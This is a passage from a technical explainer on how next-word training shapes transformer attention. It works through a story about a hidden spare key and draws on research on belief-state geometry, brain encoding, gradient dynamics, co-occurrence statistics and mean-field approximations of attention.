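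The comparison with other kinds of network is at least as informative. In a third task, associative recall, the network received a list of arbitrary pairs and then one item whose partner it had to produce. Until that item appeared, the network had no information about which pair it would need.

| Network | Pairing task, error in bits | Hidden Markov task, error in bits | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
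| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba (recurrent, with input-dependent updates) | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM (older recurrent design) | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward network without attention or recurrence | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The transformer errors here are higher than those above because the comparison used different models. All four networks were trained on prediction, and two of them failed at least one task badly. The objective therefore produces Bayesian updating only in a network with a suitable way of moving information around. Mamba, which has no attention, did better than the transformer on the hidden Markov task, so attention isn't the only suitable mechanism. Attention's clearest advantage was in recall, the task most like finding the right sentence in a long prompt.

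### Belief states, and the step to large models

Similar evidence comes from inside the network. A *belief state* is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of a process. In Chedid's example, there are two biased coins, one that lands on A 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. After A, A, B, the probability that it is the A-favouring coin is 0.8, and the probability of another A is 0.68. The orders A, B, A and B, A, A give the same result, so a predictor can discard the order and keep only the belief.

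Shai, Teixeira and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained transformers on the output of hidden Markov models. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and for one of their processes these points form a fractal. They looked for a linear projection of the final residual stream that would recover the belief states, and the projected points closely resembled the predicted fractal. The network was never given the hidden states or explicitly trained to represent beliefs about them.

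*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that a hidden Markov model dictates the whole of such a toy language, so this result doesn't show that a model will track beliefs when reading real text. The paper tests this by hiding a variable in natural-looking text, and finds that the model does track the belief state for that variable. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the finding to large language models, which develop this geometry from the context they are given.

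These follow-ups make it less likely that belief tracking is specific to tiny networks. It is still unclear how much a large model relies on it when it processes ordinary text, because nobody knows the exact posterior for a natural passage. Agarwal and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what transformers can do and leave open whether large models trained on natural text have the same internal structure.

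Their tasks also make relevant context easier to identify than it usually is. The hidden Markov sequences begin with the rules, and in the recall task the right pair contains the item in the question. But choosing "pot" over "bus" in Maria's story requires knowledge that the story doesn't state.

The transformer matched the Bayesian posterior without passing errors between layers. Predictive coding is one way to approximate Bayesian inference, and these networks used another method, so a Bayesian answer does not show that a network reached it by predictive coding.

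### The evidence from brains

Some researchers have argued in the other direction, from language models to the brain. They can use a language model's hidden states to predict, with good accuracy, the brain activity of people who hear the same words, and models that predict the next word better also tend to fit brain activity better. If this is because brains and models both predict upcoming words, predictive processing would describe something they share.

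Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, think that next-word prediction is one of many ways to discover generally useful features of language, and that those features, rather than prediction itself, explain why language models' representations predict brain activity. They recorded fMRI while five people listened to about five hours of podcast stories, and tried to predict the recordings from 97 sets of internal representations taken from language models, translation models, grammatical taggers and other systems. Representations that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity (*r* = 0.847). But success at predicting brain activity also correlated strongly with how useful a representation was for reconstructing the others, and with how well it transferred to a model that translates English into German.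 Few people would conclude from the German result that the brain is translating into German, so the next-word correlation alone doesn't show that the brain is predicting words.

They also compared layers within a language model. The late layers predict the next word best, yet they explained less of the brain's activity than the middle layers in nearly every part of the cortex examined. A defender of predictive processing could answer that the brain predicts meanings and longer stretches of speech instead of the exact next word. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) argue something similar in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*. Using brain scans of 304 people listening to stories, they found that a language model's fit to the brain data improved when they added predictions further ahead.

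More direct evidence seemed to come from brain recordings made just before a word begins. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, used upcoming words to predict listeners' neural activity up to 800 milliseconds before they heard each word. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, showed that this can happen even if listeners aren't predicting the next word. Neighbouring words carry information about each other, as in "Statue of Liberty", so a response to "Statue" will correlate with "Liberty".

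To test this, they replaced the brain data with two things that cannot predict: word vectors that represent only the current word, and a representation of the sound. Both showed the supposed signs of prediction, and the usual statistical corrections did not remove the problem. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, likewise conclude that such signals during natural listening do not reflect the brain activating a word in advance. The same dependence between words could also explain at least some of the improvement that Caucheteux and colleagues found.

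The brain may still predict upcoming words. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) notes that these methods are correlational and calls for causal experiments to test whether it does. For now, the brain data give little support to the idea that language models and brains work alike because both predict. The feature-discovery explanation fits the learned-representation account at least as well.

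### What survives

The predictive-processing account does not describe the mechanism of a standard transformer. When the model runs, it does not pass predictions down its layers or errors up them, and its attention weights are not estimates of reliability. The Bayesian reading of attention and the free-energy result don't change this conclusion, because both can hold for a head that attends to the wrong word.

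Predictive processing holds as a description of the training objective. Training rewards a network for using context that improves its predictions, and in small tasks transformers have come very close to the ideal use of that context. This explains why a model should come to favour "pot" over "bus" if it can, but not how a loss at the final blank changes the queries and keys so that the attention head treats the two words differently.

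## How next-word training rewards attention to useful context

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is the number of bits it would take to record a text using the model's predictions. A model that uses Maria's first sentence needs about 5.3 fewer bits at the blank than one that ignores it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total over a whole corpus, so it favours any change that makes reductions like this one possible.

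A saving at one blank could be a fluke, so a measure of predictive relevance needs an average over many texts. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) splits a word's context into a local part, the last few words, and a long-distance part, everything before them. Let *X* be the next word, *L* the local part and *C* the long-distance part, or one sentence from it. The average saving is the *conditional mutual information* between *X* and *C* given *L*:

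I(*X*; *C* | *L*) = average of log₂ [ P(*X* | *L*, *C*) / P(*X* | *L*) ]

Suppose many stories open by naming one of four hiding places, all equally common. The character later looks in the named place 85% of the time and in each of the others 5% of the time. Without the opening, each place has a probability of 0.25. Using the opening lowers the prediction loss by log₂(0.85 / 0.25) = 1.77 bits when the character looks in the named place and raises it by 2.32 bits when she looks elsewhere, an average reduction of 1.15 bits. Context can therefore make some predictions worse and still be relevant on average. The average reduction is never negative if the predictions use the true probabilities.

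The measure also depends on what else the model has read. A second copy of Maria's first sentence would add almost nothing. A note that the key is under the pot that matches the bus would help little until another sentence gave the colour of the bus.

A text can contain information that a model has no practical way to use. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, give the example of a text that contains a scrambled ("hashed") version of a password and later the password. In theory the scrambled version almost determines the password, but no known efficient method can recover the password from it. They therefore measure *usable information*, which is how much the context reduces the lowest loss that a given class of models can reach. Training can only reward the use of information that is usable in this sense.

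### Why earlier text helps to predict later text

People mostly mention things that bear on what they are about to say. The philosopher Paul Grice made "Be relevant" one of his maxims of conversation in 1975. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson built a theory of communication on a similar idea in *Relevance* (1986), arguing that every utterance leads its audience to expect that understanding it will be worth the effort. A reader who learns in the first line where Maria keeps her spare key expects someone to need it. The bus sentence seems odd because nothing else in the story involves a bus.

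Writers choose what to mention by judging what their readers will need, which is a kind of task relevance. These choices make later words depend statistically on earlier ones, which is predictive relevance. This would explain why a network trained only to predict often picks out the context that a person would call useful. However, some context has predictive relevance without task relevance. For example, web pages repeat menus and legal notices, and an earlier copy makes a later one much easier to predict but is no use to a reader. And because writers leave out most of what doesn't matter, ordinary text probably gives a model little practice at ignoring irrelevant details.

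Words also recur in bursts. Suppose "pot" makes up one word in 20,000 across a corpus, but one in 200 in passages that have already mentioned a pot. Using the earlier mention then lowers a model's loss on the word by log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits each time it returns.

An early experiment showed that training on bursty sequences, in which the same classes recur, can lead a transformer to use earlier context. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth character to label. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels or find the matching character earlier in the sequence. In bursty sequences, three of the eight characters belonged to the same class as the ninth. Three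 others belonged to a second class, so choosing the most common label would not work.

The test used new characters with random labels, so a network could label them correctly only by looking back at earlier examples in the sequence. Networks trained on more bursty sequences did better on this test and worse at recalling memorised labels. They also needed training data with many rare classes. Recurrent networks with as many parameters did not learn to look back when trained on the same data.

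These were images and labels, but *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) applies the idea to text by varying how often and how reliably pairs of words repeat. Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found that repetition in the training data can greatly speed up the development of heads that put most of their weight on a few positions. But burstiness can't explain the choice between "pot" and "bus", because the story has mentioned both.

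### Which predictions need distant text

Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of a text and concluded that context beyond about 100 characters added little. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek repeated the exercise with language models in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025). On web text, bits per character kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, although for poems they seemed to level off. When they trained their own model with 1.7 billion parameters, its predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final quality, while its use of long contexts improved much more slowly.

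A likely reason is that most words can be predicted from a short context. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took words that a model had predicted correctly and confidently in documents of up to 7,000 tokens, and looked for the shortest context that gave the same result. For 75–80% of these words, the last 96 tokens were enough. The test left out words that the model got wrong, and a model's first guess can be correct even when its other probabilities are wrong. When the researchers required nearly the same probabilities as with the full text, more words needed a long context.

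Another way to find the words that need distant text is to measure how much that text improves the prediction of each token. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for US government reports in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, and a long context improved the prediction by more than 2.9 bits for less than 10% of the tokens. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, used a stricter test. They counted a token only if text outside a local chunk of 4,000 tokens improved its prediction by that much and the model then predicted it well. In 10,000 reports of about 32,000 tokens each, 1.42% of the tokens passed, with between 6 and 7,127 per report. For another 25.2% of tokens, the model predicted better from the local text alone, so the distant text acted as a distractor, though this count includes very small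 differences.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, repeatedly doubled the context of three models reading novels and other books, from 2,000 tokens up to 64,000. Predictions improved most for nouns and adjectives, which carry content, and for the first token of a word, since the rest of a word is easy to guess once it has begun. Predictions also improved more for tokens that completed a phrase common in the added text. Some of the apparent benefit may be overconfidence, because with more context the models became surer of their predictions even when they were wrong.

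O'Connor and Andreas studied which features of distant text help a model predict later words. They trained a separate model for each way of damaging the first 512 tokens of a passage. They then measured how much of the usable information in those tokens each kind of damage removed, both for predicting the next 256 tokens and for predicting the 256 after that.

| Change to the earlier text | Loss for the nearer words | Loss for the further words |
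|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle the words within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Substitute older text from the same document | 55% | 69% |

Keeping only the nouns made the nearer words just 20% less useful for prediction. Shuffling words within groups of three, which can turn "dog bites man" into "man bites dog", made them 14% less useful. The models' predictions therefore benefited more from information about which words had occurred, and near which others, than from information about who did what to whom. Older text from the same document was a poor substitute for the nearer words, so general information about the topic was not enough. The experiment used a small model design from 2019 and about 100 million words of Wikipedia, and O'Connor and Andreas could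 not tell how much the results reflect English and how much they reflect the models' limits. Larger models may well extract more information from distant sentences.

Few tokens depend heavily on distant text, so the average loss is a poor measure of how well a model uses it. If the loss on 1.42% of tokens fell by 3 (in natural-log units), the average would fall by only 0.04. Fang and colleagues found almost no correlation between models' average loss on government reports and their scores on a benchmark of long documents. When they measured the loss only on tokens that the long context made much easier to predict, the correlation was −0.96.

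Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, suspect that models struggle with long texts partly because standard training weights every token equally. Fang and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens that needed the long context, and accuracy on one retrieval test rose by up to 22%. The ordinary loss still rewards the use of distant text. Qiao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens of long sequences, and its performance on long-context tests kept improving with no clear sign of levelling off.

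### How the loss changes attention

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive what backpropagation does to a single attention head. For the head at the last "green" in Maria's story, *a*(*j*) is the weight it gives to position *j*, *v*(*j*) is the value there, *s*(*j*) is the score, *g* is the head's output, and *u* is the gradient of the loss with respect to *g*. Moving the output slightly in the direction opposite to *u* lowers the loss. If the head's output directly determines the next-word probabilities, *u* comes from the prediction errors. For example, if the next word is "pot" and the model gives "pot" a probability of 0.02 and "bus" 0.3, their errors are 0.02 − 1 = −0.98 and 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. In a deeper network, *u* also depends on what the later layers do with the output.

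The first step is to find the effect of changing one weight. Since the output is the weighted sum of the values, this is the dot product of the gradient and the value:

∂*L*/∂*a*(*j*) = *u* · *v*(*j*) = *b*(*j*)

Here *L* is the loss. If *b*(*j*) is negative, more weight on position *j* would lower the loss. But the weights sum to one, so raising one score takes weight from all the other positions. For softmax, the effect of score *k* on weight *j* is

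∂*a*(*j*)/∂*s*(*k*) = *a*(*j*) × [1 − *a*(*k*)] if *j* = *k*, and −*a*(*j*) *a*(*k*) otherwise

The chain rule multiplies these effects by *b*(*j*) and adds them up over all positions:

∂*L*/∂*s*(*k*) = *a*(*k*) *b*(*k*) − *a*(*k*) × sum over *j* of *a*(*j*) *b*(*j*) = *a*(*k*) × [*b*(*k*) − mean *b*]

The mean is the attention-weighted average of *b*. Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so a score rises when the value at that position would lower the loss more than the head's current mixture of values does, and falls when that value would lower the loss less.

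Suppose the head starts with half its weight on "bus", the wrong word, and a fifth on "pot". The table shows the effect of updating the scores directly in steps of size 1, with *b* fixed and the remaining tokens treated as one position.

| Position | *b* | Starting weight | Gradient of score | Weight after one step | Weight after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bus" | +0.4 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
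| The rest | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| "pot" | −1.0 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The mean of *b* starts at zero, so the score for "bus" falls by 0.20 and the score for "pot" rises by 0.20. After that step, the mean is −0.08. The other tokens, which had matched the mean, are now worse than it, so their scores begin to fall too.

Real training cannot adjust the scores directly, because the model computes them afresh for each text from queries and keys. The gradient of the query is

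∂*L*/∂query = (1 / √*d*) × sum over *k* of ∂*L*/∂*s*(*k*) × key(*k*)

so the query moves towards the keys of helpful positions and away from those of unhelpful ones. The head from the first section that matched on "green" alone shows what this can do. Its query was (2, 0, 0, 0), and it gave "pot" and "bus" equal weights of 0.47. With *b* at −1.0 for "pot", 0.4 for "bus" and 0 for "key", one step of size 1 changes the query to about (2.02, 0.33, 0, 0). The first number, for coming right after "green", hardly moves, because "pot" and "bus" share that feature and their effects nearly cancel. The second number, for having to do with where the spare key is, grows because only "pot" and "key" have it. The weight on "pot" rises to 0.55 and the weight on "bus" falls to 0.39.

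The head computes every query by multiplying a hidden state by the same matrix of learned weights, and training changes that matrix. A change that helps in Maria's story therefore also alters the queries at other positions with similar hidden states, in this text and in every other. Over billions of words, changes that help in one passage and hurt in another tend to cancel, while those that help in many passages add up. If people in many texts look for keys where they were put earlier in the story, the matrix can come to produce queries that match hiding places, including in stories the model has never seen.

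### How attention and values reinforce each other

The values change at the same time. If training could move them directly, a step of size η would change the value at *j* by

−η × sum over *i* of *a*(*i*, *j*) *u*(*i*)

where *i* runs over all the positions that attend to *j*. Each of them pulls the value in the direction that would lower its own loss, in proportion to the attention it pays. Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop: a helpful value attracts more attention, the extra attention gives the position that uses it more influence over the value, and the value becomes more helpful still. This could explain how heads come to specialise.

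The loop does not always favour the right word. In the example above, suppose *u* has length 1 and the values also take one step of size 1. Each *b* then falls by the starting weight, from −1.0 to −1.2 for "pot" and from 0.4 to −0.1 for "bus". The value at "bus" improves more because the head gave it more weight, and the advantage of "pot" shrinks from 1.4 to 1.1. Shared weights limit this effect because the matrix that computes the value at "bus" also computes it in thousands of texts about buses, where a value that promoted "pot" would raise the loss.

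Agarwal and colleagues also simulated an attention head with five random inputs and random labels. Within about 100 steps, the head concentrated its attention on a few positions, although no input had a lasting connection with any label. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) finds a similar tendency in a simplified model where values and softmax weights learn together. So a head's attention can become sharply focused on positions that aren't relevant.

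### Why training can miss the best cue

Several results show that the rule can find relevant tokens quickly. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, studied sequences of random noise, some with a weak signal added to a few randomly placed tokens. They proved that a simple attention model can start favouring the tokens with the signal after two gradient steps. Such a model can in principle succeed if the strength of the signal grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, whereas linear classifiers need it to grow with the square root. When sequences go from 100 to 10,000 tokens, the logarithm doubles and the square root increases tenfold. This problem is much simpler than reading, because the same signal marks the relevant tokens in every sequence.

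The gradient formula also shows why learning can be slow. At the start of training, the values contain little useful information, so *b* is close to its mean everywhere. The head therefore gets almost no gradient until other parts of the network have learned something. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) analyses a small task in which the output layer learns first and attention later.

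A position that gets very little weight also gets a very small gradient. If the head had 0.999 of its weight on "bus" and 0.001 on "pot", the gradient for "pot" would be −0.0014, over a hundred times smaller than in the table, although its value would be just as helpful. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a prompt of 10,000 tokens gives each token a weight of 0.0001, so each gradient is small too. This fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that sparse attention emerges faster with shorter sequences. Sparse attention can also appear abruptly. In the task studied in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), softmax attention switched from averaging all positions to copying from the right one once there were about 300 training sequences.

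Training doesn't always find the best solution, although every run with softmax attention in that task did. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) reports that when the signal was weak and there was little regularisation (a penalty on large weights), training from a random start sometimes settled on a worse solution than training that began from the right answer. Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*, found that a model learning its matching scores through one large matrix can remain stuck in a state that contains no information about the task. Splitting the matrix into separate query and key weights, as transformers do, can help the model escape, but only if early changes in training break the symmetry that keeps it there.

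Training strengthens attention to a cue that lowers the loss, regardless of why the cue works. If the word that followed "green" earlier in the text is usually the right prediction when "green" appears again, an attention head that copies it will lower the loss, and training will strengthen that head. Once this shortcut gives the correct word a probability of 0.9, the error at that word is only 0.1, so most of the training signal for a better cue has to come from passages where the shortcut fails. If such passages are rare in the corpus, the model may keep the shortcut and make mistakes on them after training.

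A better cue must also be available in the hidden states. The calculation for Maria's story assumed that the key vector at "pot" already had a number for where the spare key is. Earlier layers have to learn from the same loss to supply that information, using gradients that reach them through the head.

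## How corpus statistics become learned representations of what goes together

A query can match "pot" only if the key vector for "pot" contains information about where the spare key is. According to the learned-representation account, the model can put that information there because of what it learned from the statistics of its training text. Training gives words vectors that reflect which words go together in the corpus. It also sets the matrices that produce queries and keys so that a word's query matches the keys of words that go with that word. In its simplest form, the account implies that someone could predict which words a head will attend to from the corpus statistics alone.

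### Words that occur together

A program can measure which words go together by counting how often they occur within a few words of each other. Raw counts mostly pick out common words such as "the", so researchers compare the counts with chance. The *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of two words *x* and *y* is

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [ P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) × P(*y*)) ]

Suppose that "key" and "door" each have a probability of 0.001 in a corpus, and that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words is "key" and "door" with a probability of 0.00002. If the words were independent, that probability would be 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. The pair is 20 times as common as chance predicts, so its pointwise mutual information (PMI), the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, is about 4.3 bits. A nearby "key" raises the probability of "door" from 0.001 to 0.02. PMI therefore measures the predictive relevance of a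 single context word across a whole corpus instead of in one text.

A network can learn PMI without anyone telling it to, as Levy and Goldberg (2014) showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. They analysed word2vec, a popular program for turning words into vectors. It gives each word one vector for its role as a word and another for its role as a neighbour. During training, the program takes real pairs from the corpus and makes *k* fake pairs for each real one by drawing a neighbour at random. It then adjusts the vectors so that their dot product distinguishes real pairs from fakes. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the best dot product, using natural logarithms, is

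word vector · neighbour vector = PMI − log *k*

In the example, with *k* = 5, the program gets 20 real "key" and "door" pairs and 5 fake ones for every such pair that chance would produce, so 80% of them are real. The program turns a dot product *z* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), which gives 0.8 when *z* = ln 4. Since ln 4 = ln 20 − ln 5, this dot product equals the PMI (ln 20) minus log *k* (ln 5).

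Shorter vectors can't fit every pair, so training favours accuracy on the frequent ones. In Levy and Goldberg's tests on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, with *k* = 5, vectors of 1,000 numbers came within about 7% of the best possible score on the training objective, while vectors of 100 numbers missed it by 39%.

Word2vec's two vectors per word resemble a transformer's query and key. The word "key" can match "door" without having a similar vector to "door", just as a query can match a key vector quite different from the hidden state that produced the query. But word2vec uses the same two vectors for a word wherever it occurs, whereas a transformer computes queries and keys from hidden states that change with the text.

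### Months, maps and family trees

A word's vector has to fit all of its neighbours at once, so co-occurrence arranges whole groups of words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies groups such as the months. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. If it depends on nothing else, the main components of the months' vectors are sines and cosines of the time of year, so the months form a circle. Historical years, which don't repeat, form an open curve, and the vectors for US states vary smoothly across the map. The researchers found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of large language models.

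The months still formed a circle in the right order after the researchers removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics. The months' links to many other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to place them on the circle. Similarly, "key" and "pot" could become related through words like "doorstep" and "hidden" even if the two seldom occur together.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extended this approach to categories. They used WordNet, a database that records, for instance, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Words that are closer in this hierarchy co-occur more often. Nava and Wyart proved that, in an idealised hierarchy where this holds, the largest differences between word vectors separate broad groups such as plants and animals, and smaller differences separate narrower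 groups such as birds and fish. Word2vec vectors fit this pattern, as did the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens.

Earlier researchers thought a similar arrangement arose because it was useful, since it would let a model change "bird" to "fish" without changing "animal". Nava and Wyart reproduced it from co-occurrence alone, so finding related words in an orderly arrangement doesn't show that a model uses the arrangement to select relevant context.

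Some evidence suggests that these associations affect what models write. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked eight chat models to pick, from a list of 16 words, the two most closely related to a given noun. A model's choices helped predict how similar its hidden states were for new words, even after the researchers controlled for standard word vectors and other models' hidden states. The result is a correlation, and relating two nouns is easier than finding the right sentence in a passage.

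### The first weights a transformer learns

Word2vec trains on pairs of words, so its link to co-occurrence is direct. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar link for transformers trained on next-token prediction. It shows that each set of weights approximates a combination of three corpus statistics early in training. Its examples come from a collection of simple children's stories.

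| Statistic | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | Which token comes directly after another | "red" is followed by "ball" or "truck" |
| Interchangeability | Which tokens come after the same tokens | "happy" and "sad" |
| Context | Which tokens occur anywhere earlier in the text | "pond" and "lake" occur before "fish" |

For a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the first two are

bigram(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*) × P(*j* | *i*) − P(*i*) / *V*

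interchangeability(*i*, *j*) = sum over *k* of bigram(*k*, *i*) × bigram(*k*, *j*)

One statistic is P(*i*) × P(*j* | *i*) minus the value this product would have if every token were equally likely to come next. The context statistic is the average probability of finding token *j* among the tokens before token *i*, minus an average that centres it on zero.

The output weights, which turn the final hidden state into next-token scores, start out as the bigram statistic. When a story reaches "red", they raise the scores of "ball" and "truck". The weights that produce the values combine the context and bigram statistics, so they also carry longer-range associations, such as between "pond" and "fish".

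The formula for the attention weights is more complicated. For each next token in the corpus, it scores every earlier token by how often that token precedes words interchangeable with the next one. It subtracts the average score, much as the gradient rule compares each position with the head's current mixture. It then assigns the result to the token just before the predicted one, because the model computes its query there, and averages over the corpus. A query at "green" therefore learns to match words that tend to come before the kinds of words that follow "green".

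When the number of training steps doubles, the main term for the output weights doubles, the one for the value weights grows about fourfold, and the one for the attention weights grows about sixteenfold. The attention weights therefore start very small and take shape last, as they did in the simpler task where the output layer learned first.

The theorem assumes a transformer with no feed-forward layers, a single attention matrix in each layer, and hidden states with one number for every token in the vocabulary. The weights must start close to zero, and each update must use the whole corpus. For a three-layer model with texts of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, the guarantee covers only about five training steps.

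The approximation held for much longer in practice. Im and colleagues trained such a model on the children's stories and compared its weights with the formulas using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. With a learning rate ten times higher, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

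They also tested Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model with feed-forward layers and many heads. Early in training, its token associations agreed strongly with the formulas in nearly every layer. That agreement then weakened. Heads in a middle layer specialised sooner than those in the early and late layers examined. But the researchers gave Pythia one token at a time, so the test measured associations between individual words and couldn't show how the model processes a passage.

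### What corpus associations leave out

Corpus statistics link "key" with "pot" weakly at best. If the two words occur together 1.2 times as often as chance predicts, their PMI is only 0.26 bits, compared with the 5.3 bits that Maria's first sentence contributed at the blank. A model can learn from the corpus that keys open doors and that people hide spare ones, but it can learn where this key is only from the story.

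In *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection*, Mehta (2025) describes a form of attention based only on co-occurrence. The method starts with a table of co-occurrence counts from a corpus, keeps the entries for words in the text, and divides each row by its total. For example, if "bank" has counts of 4 with "river" and 3 with "flooded", its weights in "river bank flooded" are 57% on "river" and 43% on "flooded". In "bank loan", all the weight is on "loan", so the method picks up different senses of "bank". Mehta also argues that only this way of applying corpus counts to a text meets certain conditions, but one of those conditions already contains the formula.

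The method fails on Maria's story. If "green" occurs equally often with "pot" and "bus", the two get equal weights. If it occurs more often with one of them, that word gets more weight in every text that contains both. Now swap the two nouns:

> Maria keeps the spare key under the green bus. A green pot went by. To get in, she looked under the green ___

The new story is odd, but the answer is now "bus". The words and their co-occurrence counts are the same as before, so the weights cannot change. Preferring nearer words doesn't help either, because it wrongly favours "bus" in the original and "pot" in the new version.

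Corpus statistics are fixed before the model reads a text, but what matters to the blank depends on the text. The learned-representation account can still explain Maria's case if the model matches hidden states that it computes from the story, rather than fixed word vectors. The matrices that compute and compare these states still come from training on the corpus. The account then needs evidence that models go beyond their average associations.

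### Replacing attention with its average

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how far a head's behaviour departs from its own average. Take all the places in a corpus where the current token is *s* and token *t* occurs earlier. *W*(*s*, *t*) is the average attention that the head gives to *t* in those places. To predict the head's attention in a particular text, they rescale these averages so that they sum to one. If no token is repeated, the formula is

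predicted weight(*t*) = *W*(*s*, *t*) / sum of *W*(*s*, *t′*) over the tokens *t′* in the text

They also replace the value at each token with that token's average value over the corpus. The result, which they call a *mean field*, depends on which tokens are present but not on their order. If "green" gives "key", "pot" and "bus" average weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.03, the predicted weights are 0.14, 0.43 and 0.43 in both versions of Maria's story. The head from the first section gave these three words weights of 0.04, 0.84 and 0.11.

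Adler and colleagues first tested whether average attention could predict a token's average hidden state at each layer of a trained model. They averaged attention over all texts, counting it as zero when a token was absent. To make the predictions, they started with the token's input vector and applied the average attention and the model's feed-forward layers, without running the model on any text. The table compares these predictions with two alternatives, using cosine similarity averaged over layers.

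| Model | Average attention | Co-occurrence counts | Token on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

In GPT-2 and Gemma-2, co-occurrence did only slightly better than ignoring other words, and the model's average attention did clearly better than both. Qwen's low co-occurrence score was partly due to numerical instability, and the score rose to 0.50 when the researchers fixed a few extreme dimensions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the layer-by-layer predictions failed because of an early feed-forward layer, although the averages described its attention about as well as in the other models. Average attention can score well on this test more easily because an average hidden state has lost most of the information specific to any one text.

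A harder test is whether a model can still predict text with average attention. Adler and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each at 19 points in training. They replaced the output of every attention head with an average wherever the current token was one of the 1,000 most frequent, which covered about 65% of positions.

For roughly the first 100 training steps, the replacement changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths, while the loss itself fell by more than 3. At this stage, the models had learned to use which tokens were present, but not their order. In all three models, which span a 75-fold range in size, the two losses began to separate around step 128, after about 270 million tokens. The gap widened sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when *induction heads* form, which find an earlier occurrence of the current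 token and attend to what came after it. By 100 billion tokens, the replacement raised the loss by 2.5 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 2.8 in the largest. A different model, OLMo-2-7B, showed a similar gap.

Larger models had lower losses with their own attention, but with average attention, models of all sizes had similar losses. Most of the advantage of size therefore came from computation that depends on the particular text. When Adler and colleagues used 4,000 frequent tokens instead of 1,000 on the smallest model, the gap appeared at the same point.

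During the first 100 or so steps, *W* hardly changed while the models learned in their other weights. Heads gave each token attention roughly in proportion to how often it occurred. After accounting for frequency, a typical head's attention varied between tokens by a factor of about 1.5, as it would with random weights, compared with more than 20 by the end of training. The early match therefore doesn't mean that heads attend to associated words at that stage.

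This is compatible with the finding by Im and colleagues that Pythia's early attention weights match the corpus formulas. They measured the match with cosine similarity, which ignores size, so the weights can point in the predicted direction while still being too small to affect attention much. Their theory also predicts that attention will grow last.

### Where models depart from their averages

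A head can depart from its average in two ways. It can distribute its attention differently, or the tokens it attends to can have unusual values because of what came before them. With *a* for the actual weights, *â* for the predicted ones, *v* for the values in this text and *μ* for their corpus averages, the difference in the head's output is

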